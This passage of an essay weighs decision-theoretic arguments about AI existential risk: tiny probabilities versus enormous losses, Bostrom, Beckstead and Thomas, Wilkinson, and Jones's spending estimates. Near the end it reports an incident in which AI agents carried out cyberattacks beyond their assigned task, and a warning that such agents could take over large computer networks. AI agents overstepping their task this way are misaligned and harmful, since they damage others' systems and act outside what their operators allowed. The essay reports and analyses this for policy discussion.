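Even if a false alarm counts as being as bad as the loss of everyone now alive, the ratio is 10^42, and a forecaster would report a 1% risk as 95%. Under asymmetric squared error, the report would fall short of 100% by only about 1 part in 10^40. Bostrom's argument concerns the last column, where so many lives are at stake that a tiny reduction in risk is worth a huge sacrifice. A forecaster can accept that argument and still report 1%.

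Doubts about the larger figure do little to weaken the argument. A reader who gives 10^52 only a one-in-a-billion chance of being right is still left with 10^43 expected lives. The assumption that people will survive for long enough matters more. Suppose the risk of extinction is r in every century and each century of survival is worth v. The expected value of the future is then

v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …] = v(1 − r)/r

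If people could remove this century's risk but not the risk in later centuries, the value would rise to v/r. The difference is exactly v, so removing this century's risk is worth one century of human life, whatever r is. At 10 billion lives a century, that is about 10^10 lives rather than 10^52. The astronomical figures therefore depend on the belief that the risk will fall close to zero and stay there. Some people expect this once humanity has settled other planets or learned to control AI, but it is a forecast about the very distant future.

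In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that some people assign extinction an unfathomably large negative value because of the future lives that would be lost, which would always make preventing it everyone's top priority. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager and say it strongly influences the AI safety community. The comparison is fair when someone argues that the probability doesn't matter because the loss is so large. It doesn't apply to everyone who mentions future generations, since a person can care about them and still put more likely dangers ahead of a one-in-a-trillion risk.

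### When precaution could also be catastrophic

Sunstein makes a practical version of Manson's objection in *Paralyzing Principle*. He accepts that society should spend money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster, but argues that every option carries risks, so guarding against all of them would forbid every option, including doing nothing.

Restricting AI could also do harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, says he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also warns that if careful developers hold back, authoritarian powers may build the technology instead. Narayanan and Kapoor go further, claiming that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, though they leave the argument for a later essay. That claim is also a forecast, and it needs the same support that they demand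 from those who want restrictions.

Suppose that a precaution costs C and prevents a loss L that would have occurred with probability p, but has a probability q of causing some other loss M. It then pays when

pL > C + qM

If L and M are equal, dividing by L gives p > q + C/L. As the losses grow, C/L shrinks to zero and the decision depends only on whether p is greater than q. With p at 2% and q at 1%, the precaution is worth taking, but if new evidence raises q to 3%, it isn't. So when both sides face a very large loss, evidence about the probabilities matters again, and may matter more than anything else. If both losses are infinite, the calculation subtracts infinity from infinity, which is undefined.

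Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) applies this kind of comparison to delay. If civilisation can last for at least a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses at most about 1% of its future. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 1% of that future. A person who cares equally about all future lives should therefore accept the delay in exchange for the cut in risk. The total number of future lives cancels out, so the conclusion is the same whether that number is 10^16 or 10^52.

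Someone who counts only people now alive will be much less patient. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths, so a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the threshold rises to about 0.38 points. Both thresholds are small compared with an extinction risk of 5% or 10%, but they exceed the whole risk for anyone who puts it at 0.01%.

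### The dispute over tiny probabilities

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that it is hard to consistently reject every argument that combines a tiny probability with an enormous value, though doing so would be a simple way to avoid Pascal's wager. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. Someone offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working, which seems a good exchange. Each later offer again multiplies the years by ten and the chance of working by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket is worth 10^50,000 years but has only about a 2 in 10^22 chance of working, so the person has almost certainly given up the extra year for nothing.

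Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features:

- It can be reckless, and recommend every exchange. A person who follows it will give up any certain benefit, however good, for a minute chance of something large enough.
- It can be timid, and at some point refuse to accept a very slightly smaller chance of success in return for any increase in the prize, however large.
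- It can approve of each exchange but still prefer the first ticket to the last. Someone with these preferences would pay to go back to the first ticket and then start exchanging again, losing money on every round.

Capping the value of an outcome is a timid response, and so is ignoring any probability below some cutoff. A cutoff also makes decisions depend on how people divide up a risk. Suppose a government ignores risks smaller than one in a million and owns 10,000 dams, each with a one-in-two-million chance of a disastrous failure this year. If it assesses the dams one at a time, it will ignore all of them, even though together they have about a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster.

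Hayden Wilkinson defends the reckless option in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). He argues that anyone who rejects it must refuse attractive exchanges like the ones above, and must either judge gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let tiny differences in probability have absurdly large effects. Their decisions may also depend on remote events that nobody can affect. Under a cap, for instance, an extra happy life adds less when total value is already close to the cap. A donor choosing between two charities might then need to find out how well people lived in an ancient civilisation. Wilkinson thinks these consequences are worse than acting on tiny probabilities.

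His position also has a serious drawback. A stranger could promise a person an enormous reward in return for their savings. If the reward is large enough, a reckless rule implies that the person should pay, however implausible the promise is. Expected value may not exist if the possible prizes grow faster than their probabilities shrink. A heavy tail leaves a LINEX forecaster without an optimal report in the same way. All three options have serious drawbacks, and philosophers have not agreed on which to accept.

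The dispute matters for AI only if the probabilities are tiny. A government that believes the risk is 5% and can cut it to 4% doesn't have to settle the dispute. An individual might have to, because one researcher's work may lower the risk by only one part in ten billion. But with 8 billion lives at stake, that reduction would save 0.8 lives in expectation, which is a large benefit from one career and doesn't depend on any assumption about the distant future.

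### Arguments from a substantial probability

The surveys of researchers show that many people who urge caution about AI put the chance of catastrophe at several per cent or more. If the risk is 5%, a measure that eliminated it would be worth taking whenever it cost less than a twentieth of the loss, so the case for acting doesn't require an extreme penalty ratio. Even a measure that cut the risk by a tenth, from 5% to 4.5%, would save 40 million lives in expectation, counting only people alive today.

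Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this reasoning. They say that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk would imply drastic policies, including much higher spending and perhaps a halt to AI development. But they object that nobody has good grounds for the 1% figure. If the risk applies to the rest of this century, a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to about 1.1 million expected deaths a year, nearly twice as many as malaria causes. A 0.01% chance amounts to about 11,000 a year, which would justify a serious research programme but probably not a halt.

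US government agencies value preventing a death at roughly $10 million. Using that value, the economist Charles Jones calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per person. Spread over 20 years, that comes to more than 5% of output a year. Jones also points out that in 2020 the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output to deal with a pandemic that threatened to kill about 0.3% of the population.

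The 5% figure assumes that the money would remove the risk completely. Jones's full model allows for spending that removes only part of the risk, and he varies the size of the risk and the effectiveness of the spending because both are unknown. He concludes that spending at least 1% of output a year can be justified even if one gives no weight to future generations. For the United States, that would be roughly $300 billion a year.

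A simpler calculation shows why effectiveness matters so much. Let s be total spending as a share of one year's output, and let h be the spending needed to halve the risk. At $10 million, a life is worth about 116 times annual output per person, so the total cost is

s + 116p × 2^(−s/h)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best level of spending, h log₂(80p/h), or zero if that is negative.

| Spending that halves the risk | Best spending if p = 1% | Best spending if p = 0.1% |
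|---|---|---|
| 1% of a year's output | 6% | 3% |
| 10% | 30% | 0 |
| 50% | 34% | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

As halving the risk becomes more expensive, the best budget at first rises, because each halving is still worth buying and costs more. It falls to zero once even the first dollar reduces the risk by too little to be worth spending. The best budget also depends on the probability p. If halving the risk costs 10% of a year's output, the best budget is 30% when p is 1% and zero when p is 0.1%. If the argument depended on an unlimited loss, the best budget would be above zero in every row.

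Jones also studied the benefits of AI in an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). If AI only makes people richer, those who are already well off should accept little risk of extinction for it. If it could also extend their lives, they should accept much more, because the benefit and the risk are then both measured in lives.

### How people argue for precaution now

Recent policy arguments about AI mostly rely on finite losses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than a hundred experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report relies on limited evidence from tests and early incidents, treats acting too soon as a real drawback, and leaves the choice of policy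 to governments.

One of its examples shows how a fairly low probability can justify a precaution. In 2025, several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies did not need to show that such help was likely. The burden of these safeguards is small compared with the harm of a biological attack, so the threshold probability for adding them is low, though well above zero.

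In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor make a case for policies that doesn't rely on an unlimited loss or a substantial probability of extinction. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and want governments to prepare for many possible outcomes by strengthening defences against cyberattacks, requiring companies to report incidents and funding research that would reduce the uncertainty. They oppose policies that would keep powerful AI in the hands of a few companies, partly because that could create other dangers. In their essay on risk estimates, they similarly recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible. A government should also ask how well those policies would work if the risk were high. Better defences take time to build, so this approach is weakest if AI improves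 very quickly.

In September 2026, Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his two main reasons. The first is that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, which could speed up progress further. The second is that OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, more capable agents that behaved this way could take over large computer networks and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

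This argument extrapolates from an incident that has already happened to a larger but still finite loss. If the damage would be $300 billion and slowing down would cost $30 billion, the delay would have to cut the probability of the damage by more than ten percentage points to be worthwhile. The probability must therefore be above 10% to begin with, unless slowing down also reduces the risk of something worse. Amodei believes it would, and says that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the chance that something goes seriously wrong, if researchers used the time well.

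He also takes the downsides of delay seriously. He does not want to halt development, and he wants any slowdown to leave the United States and its allies ahead of China. His plan starts with independent evaluators working inside each company, followed by coordination among companies in democratic countries and then among governments. Coordination matters because a company that slows down alone bears all the disadvantages of the delay but may hardly reduce the risk if its competitors carry on. It may also matter to readers that Anthropic would help to set the pace and that, according to The Indian Express, it is preparing to sell shares to the public.

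Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully companies train and test their models and on how governments regulate them, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. If he is right, a single published probability of catastrophe is a poor guide to policy, because it mixes futures in which people take precautions with futures in which they don't. Governments need two estimates, one with a given precaution and one without it, and should compare the difference with C/L. The Hugging Face attack is evidence that AI agents can do harm nobody asked them to do, but it is of little help in estimating how much an extra year of safety research would lower the risk.
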